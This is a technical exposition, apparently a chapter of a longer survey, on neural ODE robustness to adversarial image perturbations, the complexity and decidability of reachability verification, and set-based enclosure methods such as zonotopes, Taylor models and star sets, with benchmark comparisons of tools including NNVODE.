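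*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to both arguments. If f is zero everywhere, no trajectories cross and nothing moves after time T, but the model passes every perturbation on unchanged. In the paper's tests without noisy training images, TisODE had only 0.4% accuracy on digits under a PGD attack of size 0.3, compared with 0.29% for an ordinary neural ODE.

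Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. They designed a neural ODE block whose weight matrix has the same form as the spiral's, with opposite off-diagonal entries and a small damping term on the diagonal, although they set the damping to zero in most experiments. The block at first seemed to make image classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with this block as its first layer kept 62.4% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while an ordinary residual network kept 45.2% even though its training had included attacked images.

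Huang and colleagues then repeated the attack with different solvers. Accuracy was 0% with a fixed step size, but between 58% and 71% with adaptive solvers, which adjust the step size as they run. An ordinary neural ODE showed the same pattern, with 0% for fixed steps and 36% to 43% for an adaptive solver. They concluded that adaptive steps obscure the gradient that the attacker follows, because the steps change as the input changes. In one test, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 during the attack. The inputs that fool the model still exist, but the attack finds them less often.

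Changing the solver also changes the function that the model computes, so this comparison alone is inconclusive. Other attacks on the models with adaptive solvers provide better evidence. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, accuracy fell to 0% for the classifier with the new first layer and 39.8% for the residual network. Under an attack that uses the model's outputs instead of gradients to estimate its direction, the figures were 11.7% and 66.0%. Later work fits this explanation. De Marinis and colleagues recount that Carrara and colleagues increased robustness by running the solver at test time with a looser error tolerance than the one used in training, which attackers usually use too.

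This doesn't explain all of the 2019 results, because Yan and colleagues used Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1. Their neural ODEs may really have been somewhat harder to fool than the convolutional networks they tested. But the evidence for this comes only from tests, and the non-crossing argument doesn't guarantee it.

### Why eventual convergence is not enough

Several of these designs aim for *asymptotic stability*, which means that trajectories starting near a resting point stay near it and eventually converge to it. This says little about a classifier that reads the state at t = 1. Take the equation

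x₁' = −x₁ + 20·x₂

x₂' = −x₂

Every trajectory converges to the origin, and both eigenvalues of the matrix are −1. But if two trajectories start 1 apart in the x₂ direction, their difference at time t is (20t·e^(−t), e^(−t)). They are 7.4 apart at t = 1 and come together only later. Replacing 20 with a larger number can make the peak separation arbitrarily large. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) objects to using asymptotic stability as a route to robustness for the same reason.

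The logarithmic 2-norm here is 9, which indicates the danger, but the bound it gives at t = 1, about 8,100, is very loose. Measuring x₂ in units 20 times smaller tightens the bound considerably. In the rescaled coordinates the field contracts at a rate of 0.5, and converting back to the original distance multiplies the bound by 20, so the separation at t = 1 is at most 20·e^(−0.5), or about 12. A good choice of coordinates can therefore give a verifier a much tighter bound, but for a nonlinear field the verifier has to search for suitable coordinates.

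Eigenvalues are misleading in another way when the field is nonlinear. The stability proof of Huang and colleagues relies on the Jacobian's eigenvalues having negative real parts at every state, but Kuang and Lin point out that this condition does not guarantee that a nonlinear system is stable. The spiral inside the activation function satisfies the condition everywhere, but nearby trajectories can still separate at a rate of 0.85 in the regions where the slopes differ.

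Kang and colleagues' method comes closer to a bound at finite times. It trains the model to place each image's features near a stable resting point of the equation, and fixes the last layer so that different classes end up far apart. Under PGD attacks, its accuracy exceeded TisODE's by up to 44 percentage points on digits and 53 on CIFAR-10. To make the resting points stable, training pushes each diagonal entry of the Jacobian to be negative and larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined. By the row formula above, this condition is equivalent to a negative logarithmic ∞-norm. If the condition held at every state, the field would contract from the start. But training imposes it only at the starting states and on average over the data, so individual inputs can violate it.

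### Building slow growth into the model

De Marinis and colleagues lower the rate directly, by looking for the smallest change to the weight matrix A that brings the rate to a chosen target. For a change of a given size, an inner search looks for the direction that brings the rate closest to the target. An outer search then adjusts the size until the rate reaches the target. On the spiral, lowering the rate from −0.1 to −0.5 requires subtracting 0.4 from both diagonal entries of A. The method then freezes A and retrains the other layers with their norms fixed, so that they can't undo the change by stretching distances.

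The paper also tests two simpler ways of lowering the rate. One subtracts the same number from every diagonal entry of A. The other uses the equation x' = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), which is nonexpansive, meaning no two trajectories ever move further apart. Its Jacobian J is −AᵀDA, where D is the diagonal matrix of σ's positive slopes, so e·Je is minus a weighted sum of squares and is never positive. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits under FGSM attacks of increasing size.

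| Model | No attack | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 97.7% | 74.7% | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Minimal weight change | 97.7% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 46.9% |
| Equal shift of the diagonal | 91.0% | 82.1% | 66.9% | 44.0% |
| Nonexpansive by design | 90.2% | 81.1% | 65.7% | 43.7% |

The four numbers in the minimal change's row overstate its clear lead, because the target rate was chosen separately for each attack size. They don't describe a single model, and a real defender doesn't know the attack size in advance. Forbidding expansion lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points on digits, but on CIFAR-10 the nonexpansive model slightly outperformed standard training, 75.2% to 74.6%. The method roughly doubles the training time. Computing the minimal change takes seconds for a 64-by-64 matrix and minutes for a 1,000-by-1,000 one.

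*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* examines how such limits reduce expressive power. If only the flow's expansion or only the norms of the surrounding layers are limited, the model can still approximate any continuous function, because the unrestricted part can supply the missing stretch. If both are limited, it can't. For example, a model that can stretch distances by at most a factor of 5 can't closely approximate f(x) = 10x. The paper also bounds the accuracy lost by changing A. If s is the largest factor by which the change can stretch a vector, and C is the largest distance from the origin that the original states reach, the gap d between the old and new trajectories satisfies d' ≤ δ·d + s·C, where δ is the target rate. If the gap starts at zero, it is at most s·C·(e^δ − 1)/δ after one time unit.

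Zakwan and colleagues keep the equation's form and add a penalty to the training loss. The most direct version penalises the Jacobian wherever the dynamics fail to contract, but it covers only the states that training trajectories visit. For equations of the form x' = σ(Wx + b), they derive a condition on the weights that guarantees contraction at all states. Each diagonal entry of W must be negative enough to outweigh the absolute values of the other entries in its row and column, even when its neuron has the smallest possible slope and the others have the largest. For convolutional layers, a similar condition applies directly to the filters, with the centre of each filter serving as the diagonal entry, which avoids building the huge matrix W.

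The condition is stricter than necessary. The spiral fails it even without an activation function, because 2 and −2 no longer cancel once their absolute values are taken. Adding a penalty encourages a model to meet the condition but doesn't ensure that it will, so a guarantee requires checking the final weights.

In the experiments, clean accuracy stayed at 98% on digits and 88% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Under PGD attacks of size 0.03, accuracy rose from 36% to 66% on digits and from 11% to 26% on clothing. These gains are larger than the contraction alone would suggest. The penalty's target is a logarithmic norm of −1, but the equation runs for only 0.1 time units, so meeting it guarantees only a 10% reduction in the distance between trajectories. The comparison model presumably expanded distances.

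To check for obscured gradients, Zakwan and colleagues also attacked the contractive model with images designed to fool the ordinary one. The contractive model classified 89.3% of these correctly, compared with 64.9% when the PGD attack used the contractive model's own gradients. Those gradients therefore help an attacker, which suggests they are not obscured, although an attack that needs no gradients would have been a stronger test.

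Kuang and Lin remove the need for a penalty by constructing fields that are always nonexpansive. They prove that a Lipschitz field is nonexpansive in the 1-norm (the sum of the coordinate differences) or the ∞-norm exactly when it has the form

f(x) = −γx + φ(x),

where the Lipschitz constant of φ in that norm is at most γ. The proof for the ∞-norm is short. Add γ to every diagonal entry of the Jacobian, with γ large enough to make them all nonnegative. The row totals in the logarithmic norm then equal the row totals in the ordinary norm, and nonexpansiveness keeps them at or below γ. So one can train any network φ, compute an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant and use that as γ. Every setting of the weights gives a nonexpansive field, and ordinary gradient training works without further restrictions.

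Computing the bound in these norms requires only row or column sums, which takes about as much work as evaluating the network once. For layers of width d, this takes on the order of d² operations, compared with d³ for the simplest 2-norm bound and roughly d^3.5 for tighter ones. The two experiments so far are small. One fits a planar flow to 20 pairs of start and end points, and the other learns a model of four people influencing one another's opinions from 100 trajectories.

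This limits the range of systems that the method can represent. Kuang and Lin prove that a two-dimensional linear system with a diagonalisable matrix is nonexpansive in some weighted version of these norms only if it turns no faster than it decays. The spiral turns at a rate of 2 and decays at a rate of 0.1, so no choice of weights makes it nonexpansive. An oscillation that meets this condition loses at least 99.8% of its amplitude in every full turn, whereas the spiral loses 27%. The condition therefore rules out most lightly damped mechanical systems, even though a spring or pendulum with a little friction is stable.

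## Whether verification can be decided, and at what cost

Given a bound on how fast trajectories separate, a finite number of simulations can cover every starting state. A program can therefore always check a Lipschitz vector field over a bounded time, up to a chosen tolerance. But the number of simulations grows exponentially with both the time span and the dimension.

### Counting the simulations

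Suppose the starting states fill a cube with side 1, the Lipschitz constant L and the time span T multiply to LT = 5, and every final state must be known to within 0.1, measured by the largest coordinate difference. Half of this tolerance can cover the solver's error, and the other half can cover the gap between the trajectory from any starting state and the trajectory from the nearest simulated one. That gap can grow by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so it must start at no more than 0.05/148. A grid with spacing 0.1/148 is fine enough, with about 1,480 points along each side of the cube.

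A one-dimensional model then needs 1,480 simulations, a two-dimensional one 2.2 million, and a five-dimensional one about 7·10¹⁵. At a million simulations per second, the five-dimensional case would take about 230 years. Doubling the time span would raise the number of simulations for that case to about 5·10²⁶.

If every simulated final state is more than 0.1 from the unsafe region, all the true final states are safe. Otherwise, some true trajectory ends within 0.15 of that region. The program always stops with one of these two answers. It can check the whole reachable tube the same way, because states that move at a bounded speed can't go far between closely spaced times.

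A better bound on separation greatly reduces the number of simulations needed. If the field is nonexpansive in this norm, the factor of 148 becomes 1, and 10 points per dimension are enough. This requires 100,000 simulations in five dimensions, but still 10²⁰ in twenty.

Computing even a single trajectory very precisely can take a lot of computation. Kawamura (2010), in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, studied equations whose state is one number and whose right-hand side is Lipschitz and easy to compute. Euler's method can find the solution at time 1 to n binary digits using memory polynomial in n, but its number of steps grows exponentially with n. Kawamura proved that some of these equations are PSPACE-hard to solve, so a fast method for them would give a fast method for every problem solvable in polynomial memory, which most experts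 consider impossible. For verification, this difficulty matters less than the dimension of the state, since a tolerance of 0.1 takes only three or four binary digits.

### A computer inside a small network

No method is likely to beat exponential growth in every case, because even a small network can perform any computation when it runs repeatedly on its own output. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that ReLU networks of width 4, meaning at most four neurons per layer, can do this by simulating Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time.

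The first task is to store a whole tape in one number. Bournez and colleagues use base 4, with the digit 1 for the tape symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, so the tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 0.484375. Binary doesn't work because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number. Reading the first binary digit also requires a jump at 1/2, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

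A code that starts with 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and a code that starts with 3 lies between 0.75 and 1. No valid code falls in between, so the network can rise continuously from 1 to 3 across the gap:

first digit = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)

For the example, this gives the digit 1. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the digit gives 0.9375, the code for the remaining tape 1, 1. To put a digit d in front of a tape, the network computes (x + d)/4.

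One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the head. Another holds the machine's internal state in its first few digits, followed by the tape to the right. When the head moves, a digit passes from one coordinate to the other. A third coordinate is scratch space.

The fourth coordinate handles starting states that don't encode anything. A verification query covers a box of starting states, and almost no point in a box is a valid code. The network's behaviour at the other points is arbitrary, so one of them might reach the target region even if the machine accepts no tape. These points can't all be converted to valid codes first, because any continuous map from a box into the set of valid codes is constant.

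So the network flags invalid codes instead. Before each step it checks the leading digits, and if one of them is not 1 or 3, the fourth coordinate, which serves as the flag, rises above zero and stays there. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its leading digit is 0, so the flag rises to 1/2 in the first iteration. The target region requires a flag of exactly 0, so this starting state can no longer reach it. The network doesn't check digits that the machine hasn't read, but those digits haven't affected the result.

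### How the time limit sets the difficulty

*Reachability* asks whether any state in a starting box reaches a target box within T iterations. If the target is the unsafe region, the system is safe when the answer is no. Bournez and colleagues prove that the difficulty of answering depends on how T is specified.

| Time limit | Difficulty | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written in unary, as T tally marks | NP-complete | A program can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case |
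| Written in binary | NEXP-complete | No method takes polynomial time in every case |
| None | Undecidable | No program answers correctly in every case |

The notation matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits. The second row is harder largely because a short input can specify a very long run. The first row is the relevant one for readers who expect computation to grow with the number of time steps.

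The problem in the first row stays in NP because each ReLU is either on or off at each step. For a fixed pattern of on and off, the whole run is a linear function of the starting state. So if a counterexample exists, there is one whose coordinates are reasonably short fractions, and a program can check it by running the network.

With no time limit, a verification method that always worked could also determine whether any given computer program ever stops, which is impossible. Simulation will eventually reveal that a system is unsafe if it is, but any sound verifier must leave some safe systems unresolved. The proof uses only one starting state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) had already proved undecidability from a single starting state for ReLU controllers, even when the system they control is trivial.

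The construction also shows how the grid method fails. Each shift of the tape multiplies the distance between two codes by 4, so ten shifts multiply it by about a million.

### From the network to the differential equation

Bournez and colleagues extend all three rows of the table to neural ODEs with five-dimensional states, but only for the output of one particular solver. If a network layer computes σ(Wx + b), they associate it with two equations,

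x' = (W − I)x + b and x' = σ(x) − x,

where I is the identity matrix. One Euler step of size 1 on the first equation gives x + (W − I)x + b = Wx + b, and a step on the second then applies σ. A *splitting scheme*, which handles parts of a vector field one after another, can thus reproduce the network layer by layer. The field has to change with time, because each layer has its own weights. The fifth dimension comes from replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

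The exact solution behaves differently. With W = −1 and b = 0, the first equation is the earlier example x' = −2x, where an Euler step of size 1 flips the sign of x and the exact flow doesn't. Exact flows also never merge two states, whereas a machine that overwrites a symbol can turn two different tapes into the same one. (The published proof assumes invertible weight matrices, and leaky-ReLU layers with such matrices can't merge states either. The Euler steps above don't need that assumption.)

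The theorem shows that the output of a solver with a coarse step can be undecidable. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the exact flow of a Lipschitz, piecewise-linear field that doesn't depend on time can simulate every Turing machine.

Exact flows of other kinds of equation can simulate Turing machines. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) constructs time-dependent vector fields in the plane that do this despite small perturbations. It encodes the machine's configurations as whole numbers, which stay well separated but take up unbounded space. Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu showed in 2008 that polynomial differential equations can simulate Turing machines.

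*One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, 2026) goes further for machines that always halt. It constructs a polynomial field that performs the same computation with every Euler step size up to 1 and along the exact flow, while the state stays in a fixed box. If the machine's memory needs a resolution of 2^(−s), the construction tolerates disturbances only up to 2^(−512s). Even s = 10 requires more than 5,000 binary digits of precision, while standard double-precision numbers have 53.

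A neural network could approximate one of these polynomial fields to within the permitted disturbance throughout the box, and the network's exact flow would then carry out the same computation. Predicting the polynomial field's output is PSPACE-complete in general, so the exact flows of neural ODEs are probably hard to predict too. This argument doesn't extend to undecidability, because simulating a machine with more memory requires a smaller disturbance, and so a different network.

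A solver on a real computer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, so it has finitely many possible states. If the field doesn't change with time, the solver must eventually repeat a state, so its reachability problem is decidable in principle. But five double-precision coordinates allow up to 2³²⁰ states, far too many to enumerate. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying ordinary networks in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete.

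### The trouble with exponentials

For a single pass through a ReLU network, exact verification is decidable, because a program can try every combination of units being on or off. With sigmoid or tanh, nobody knows whether it is. Both functions contain exponentials, so a question about such a network becomes a statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and e^x. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides all such statements when e^x is left out, and asked whether one exists when it is included. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (April 2026) still lists the answer as unknown. A procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

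Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that Tarski's question has a positive answer if and only if verification is decidable for networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation. A positive answer would therefore make verification decidable for tanh networks. Decidability for tanh networks may not imply a positive answer, because a method that works only for tanh wouldn't cover networks that also use the other activations.

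The solutions of a neural ODE still involve exponentials when its activations are ReLUs. As long as no ReLU switches, the field is linear, and its solutions contain terms like the spiral's e^(−0.1t)·cos 2t. With tanh, the solution usually has no closed form.

### Allowing a tolerance

Verifiers can avoid this obstacle by answering a slightly looser question. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) studies *delta-decisions*, in which the program may treat a condition as met if it is within a tolerance δ of being met, where δ can be any positive number. For the spiral, the exact question is whether any trajectory from the usual square reaches x₂ = 0.9. The program must return either "no" or "some trajectory reaches 0.9 − δ".

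The true peak is 0.878. With δ = 0.01, no trajectory reaches 0.89, so "no" (safe) is the only correct answer. With δ = 0.05, some trajectories reach 0.85, so both answers are correct and the program may give either. The program is therefore sound, but it may fail to confirm that a safe system is safe. A small enough δ resolves any case with a positive margin. If the peak were exactly 0.9, "yes" (unsafe) would be correct at every δ.

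These looser questions are decidable even with exponentials. For bounded problems with Lipschitz differential equations, delta-decisions are PSPACE-complete, partly because these problems include the equations that Kawamura studied. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) extends the approach to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, and applies it to highly nonlinear examples.

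Allowing a tolerance makes verification decidable, but it may still require a lot of computation. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification with a tolerance is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with tanh, sigmoid and most other common activations, both for a single pass and for a time limit written in unary.

### What this implies for a trained network

All of these hardness results are about families of problems. They rule out a method that is fast, or always correct, on every member of the family, and Wurm notes that a hard family may still contain easy cases. A single yes-or-no question about one network can't be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. Reachability can still be undecidable for a fixed network, however, when the starting state varies. Bournez and colleagues obtain such a network by simulating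 a universal machine, which takes another machine's program as part of its input.

The Turing machine simulations seem sensitive to small changes in their weights, since each tape shift magnifies errors fourfold, so training might never produce them. But *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that other hard cases remain hard after random changes to every weight. The proof translates logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The margin between safe and unsafe grows in proportion to the length of the formula, so the noise almost never changes the answer. If a sound and complete verifier handled all such noisy networks in polynomial time on average, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most experts doubt.

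Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and the theorem covers a single pass through a network, not a trajectory. Bournez and colleagues suggest in an appendix that complexity explains why verifiers slow down on long time spans. They are more careful in the main text, where they say that worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. That seems right, because nobody has shown that training produces anything like a Turing machine.

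How much a trained field expands distances is probably a better guide to how hard it is to verify. Bournez and colleagues believe that a network that never expands distances would not fall under the two harder rows of their table, but they haven't proved it. For a contracting flow that doesn't change with time, an unlimited time span need not be a problem. All trajectories approach the same resting point, so if that point is safely away from the unsafe region, they can reach the region only during a limited time. On the spiral, every trajectory from the usual square is less than 0.9 from the origin after 2.1 time units, so a verifier needs to check only the first 2.1 units to prove that x₂ never reaches 0.9.

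## Reachable sets and why their enclosures grow

Covering a set of starting states with separate simulations takes too many runs once the state has more than a few dimensions. *Set propagation* moves the whole set forward at once. The verifier encloses the starting set in a shape that is easy to store, advances the shape by one time step, enlarges it to cover whatever the calculation left out, and repeats from the result. This proves that the exact solution of the learned equation is safe if the enclosures cover every moment and stay small enough to contain no unsafe states.

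### One step and its error bound

Every trajectory satisfies x(t) = x₀ + ∫ f(x(s)) ds, where the integral runs from 0 to t. *Picard iteration* puts a guess for the trajectory into the right-hand side, which gives a better guess, and repeats. On the spiral, starting from the constant guess x₀, two rounds give the polynomial

x₀ + t·Ax₀ + ½t²·A²x₀.

The starting state is still a variable in this formula, so one polynomial approximates the trajectories from all starting states. The verifier then needs a bound on the error.

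To find an error bound, the method tries a number r as the most that any coordinate of the true trajectory can differ from the polynomial during the step, and puts the polynomial plus this error into the integral. For the usual starting square, of side 0.2 around (1, 0), and a step of 0.1, the result lies within 0.0015 + 0.21r of the polynomial, where 0.0015 bounds the next term of the series and 0.21r bounds the effect of the assumed error. The bound holds if this total is no more than r. With r = 0.001 the total is 0.0017, which is too large, but with r = 0.002 it is 0.0019, which is small enough. The integral then maps every curve within 0.002 of the polynomial to another such curve, so one of these curves must be a solution. Since each starting state has only one solution, the true trajectory stays within 0.002 of the polynomial.

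*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses the same check for nonlinear fields, enlarging the guess until it passes and then repeating the calculation to tighten it. The check also limits the step size. With a step of 0.5 on the spiral, the factor rises from 0.21 to 1.05, and no guess can pass.

Another method replaces the vector field with a linear one during each step and treats the difference as an unknown input. This is circular, because the size of the difference depends on the reachable set, which in turn depends on the difference. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, start with an enlarged version of the previous step's error set and recompute until the assumed error set contains the computed one. This took one to three rounds per step in their benchmarks.

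### How boxes grow on a field that shrinks

The simplest shape is a *box*, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Most linear maps turn an upright box into a tilted or skewed shape, so the verifier must enclose it in a new, larger box. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and *Asymptotically minimal contractors based on the centered form* (2023) describes it as strong for boxes.

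On the spiral, a box extends a distance w from its centre in each coordinate. After a short time h, a point that starts at (e₁, e₂) relative to the centre has first coordinate (1 − 0.1h)·e₁ + 2h·e₂. Both e₁ and e₂ can be as large as w, so the new enclosing box has half-width (1 + 1.9h)·w. Over many short steps, the half-width grows by a factor of e^(1.9t), which is about 1.8·10⁸ by t = 10, while the true set shrinks to 37% of its original size. The exponent 1.9 is the logarithmic ∞-norm of A, which gave the same useless growth bound for pairs of trajectories.

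In the safety example, the box becomes too large to prove safety long before that. From about t = 1.35 it contains states with x₂ above 0.9, although no trajectory from the starting square reaches x₂ = 0.9.

Shorter steps make the enclosure less accurate here, unlike in most calculations, because the verifier re-encloses the set more often. At t = 10, the growth factor is about 5 million with steps of 0.1 and about 120 million with steps of 0.01. If each step rotated the square by exactly a quarter turn, its sides would line up with the axes after every step and there would be no wrapping.

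### Why zonotopes work for linear dynamics

A *zonotope* is a set defined by a centre c and vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators. It contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p·g_p in which each coefficient α lies between −1 and 1. The starting square is a zonotope with centre (1, 0) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

The verifier applies a linear map by multiplying the centre and each generator by the map's matrix. After a step of 0.1 on the spiral, the centre is (0.970, −0.197) and the generators are (0.097, −0.020) and (0.020, 0.097). This zonotope is the exact image of the square, tilted by 0.2 radians, so the verifier doesn't need to enclose it in a new shape. The sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries in a coordinate gives the half-width of the set around the centre in that coordinate. The verifier can use the resulting box for a safety check and still continue from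 the zonotope. At t = 10 the box has a half-width of 0.049, compared with about 18 million when the set is replaced by a box at every step.

Zonotopes also take little memory. According to *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021), a zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have 2·C(p, n−1) faces, where C counts the ways to choose n−1 generators from p. With 20 generators in five dimensions, a zonotope can have 9,690 faces, but its centre and generators can be stored as 105 numbers.

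Adding an error set, an operation called a Minkowski sum, is just as simple. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) describes it as adding the two centres and joining the two lists of generators. Suppose every step of 0.1 on the spiral adds an error of up to 0.0001 to each coordinate. After 100 steps, these errors have increased the zonotope's half-width by less than 0.01, because the spiral keeps shrinking the old ones, whereas with boxes they would have added about 3,000.

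But the list now has 202 generators instead of two. Verifiers limit its length with *order reduction*, which typically keeps the longest generators and encloses the others in a box. This brings back some wrapping, but only for the part of the set that the shorter generators describe.

A safety proof must also cover the times between steps. A common approach is to put a zonotope around two consecutive sets and add a margin, because trajectories are curved. For the spiral with steps of 0.1, the highest x₂ in any of the zonotopes is 0.877, at t = 2.3. The acceleration, A²x, never exceeds 4.43 in length here, so x₂ can rise at most 0.006 above a straight line between two steps. Therefore x₂ stays below 0.89, which proves the system is safe.

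### What a nonlinearity does to a set

A network alternates linear maps with activation functions such as tanh. A linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, but it generally doesn't turn a box into another box. Boxes are better suited to tanh, because applying it to every coordinate of a box gives exactly another box, whose limits are the tanh of the old limits. Applying tanh to a zonotope generally gives a curved shape that is not a zonotope, so the verifier has to replace tanh with a straight line and add a bound on the error.

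If the input to a neuron ranges from −1 to 1, tanh x stays within 0.06 of the line 0.82x. The verifier multiplies the neuron's entry in each generator by 0.82 and adds a generator of length 0.06. If the input ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, a different line stays within 0.0001 of tanh x. Zonotopes are therefore much more precise for small sets than for large ones.

Linearisation errors can make an enclosure grow without bound even when the true set is shrinking. Suppose a field shrinks half-widths at a rate of 0.1, as the spiral does, but linearisation errors add w² per unit of time to an enclosure of half-width w, so that w' = −0.1w + w². An enclosure that starts at w = 0.09 shrinks towards zero, but one that starts at w = 0.12 becomes infinite at about t = 17.9.

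Zonotopes also lose the connection between a number and its square. Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate this with the equation x' = −x + x², a time step of 1 and starting states α between −1 and 1. The main terms of the step are 0.368α + 0.632α². A zonotope can't store α², so the verifier replaces it by 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is a new coefficient between −1 and 1, and the sum ranges from −0.368 to 1. If the verifier keeps α², it ranges only from −0.054 to 1, because α² is always large when α is close to −1. (Neither range is a finished enclosure. The true trajectory from −1 ends at −0.225, and a further error term has to cover such differences.)

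### Shapes that keep more information

A *polynomial zonotope* keeps terms like α². Each generator can be multiplied by a product of powers of the coefficients, such as α₁²α₂, so the set can be curved. The verifier can still apply a linear map exactly, by multiplying the generators by the map's matrix. For tanh, it substitutes a polynomial, which gives another polynomial zonotope, and adds a term to cover the approximation error.

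With 20 coefficients and a degree of up to 10, there are about 30 million possible terms, so Kochdumper and Althoff's *sparse* version stores only the terms that occur. They tested it on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard equation whose trajectories settle into a repeating cycle. When the set was not split into pieces, only sparse polynomial zonotopes were precise enough to verify that the cycle is stable. The computation with them took 16.5 seconds, compared with 9.3 for ordinary zonotopes.

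A *Taylor model* consists of a polynomial, usually in the starting state and time, plus an interval for the error in each coordinate, like the polynomial for the spiral with its error of 0.002. Kochdumper and Althoff show that polynomial zonotopes can represent any set that a Taylor model can. A linear map transforms the polynomial part exactly, but the error intervals form a box, so they are subject to wrapping. Shen and Chou mention several remedies, including changing the coordinates at each step.

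A *star set* consists of a centre, some basis vectors and linear constraints on their coefficients. A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. Linear maps change the centre and basis vectors but not the constraints.

The constraints make star sets useful for ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input can have either sign, the verifier can split the star in two, constraining the input to be positive in one copy and negative in the other. The result is exact, but the number of stars can double at every such neuron. To reduce computation, the verifier can instead keep a single star and enclose the graph of ReLU in a triangle. Tanh is curved everywhere, so star methods have to over-approximate it.

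| Shape | What it stores | Under a linear map | Under tanh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | Two limits per coordinate | Usually needs a larger box | Exact |
| Zonotope | Centre and generators | Exact | Line plus error |
| Polynomial zonotope | Generators with products of coefficients | Exact | Polynomial plus error |
| Taylor model | Polynomial and error intervals | Exact except for the error intervals | Polynomial plus larger error intervals |
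| Star set | Centre, vectors and linear constraints | Exact | Linear bounds as new constraints |

### NNVODE and the tools it builds on

Three general reachability tools appear in most comparisons. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, works mainly with zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes. Flow*, a C++ program, uses Taylor models. JuliaReach, a Julia toolbox, uses Taylor models for nonlinear equations.

Reachability tools such as CORA and Flow* were designed for handwritten equations and can be fast on them. In a 2019 competition, CORA needed 11.8 seconds and Flow* 18.7 for a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with four state variables. Kochdumper and Althoff enclosed the reachable sets of a gene regulation model with 48 state variables in 122 seconds.

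Manzanas Lopez and colleagues adapted these methods to neural ODEs in 2022 with a tool called NNVODE. It accepts any sequence of layers that includes at least one neural ODE, and uses the output set of each layer as the input set of the next. It uses star sets for ordinary layers and linear neural ODEs, and CORA's zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear neural ODEs. It can also handle a feedback loop between a controller and a learned model if the user writes out the loop's rounds as a sequence of layers, and the paper includes a cruise-control study of this kind.

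The first experiment compares CORA's methods on a damped oscillator. Each method either uses fixed settings or adapts them as it runs. The table gives times in seconds on a desktop computer, and a dash means the method did not finish within two hours.

| Added dimensions | Zonotopes, fixed | Zonotopes, adaptive | Polynomial zonotopes, fixed | Polynomial zonotopes, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
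| 0 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
| 1 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 2 | 441.0 | – | – | – |

Each added dimension multiplied the time of the fastest method by three or four. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets, but the differences were visible only in enlarged plots. This comparison may not be a good test of polynomial zonotopes. The appendix lists only layers without activation functions for the oscillator's equation, and if that list is complete, the equation is linear and has no curvature for them to capture. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the fixed zonotope method for all the other nonlinear models.

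They then compared NNVODE with other tools. The table shows how long the longest run on each model took, in seconds, using the largest starting set for the two spirals. The fixed-point attractor is a small recurrent network, and the cartpole is a pole that a controller balances on a moving cart.

| Model | Time span | Flow* | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear spiral | 10 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
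| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | No result | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | No result | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 2 | No result | 35.5 | 834.7 |

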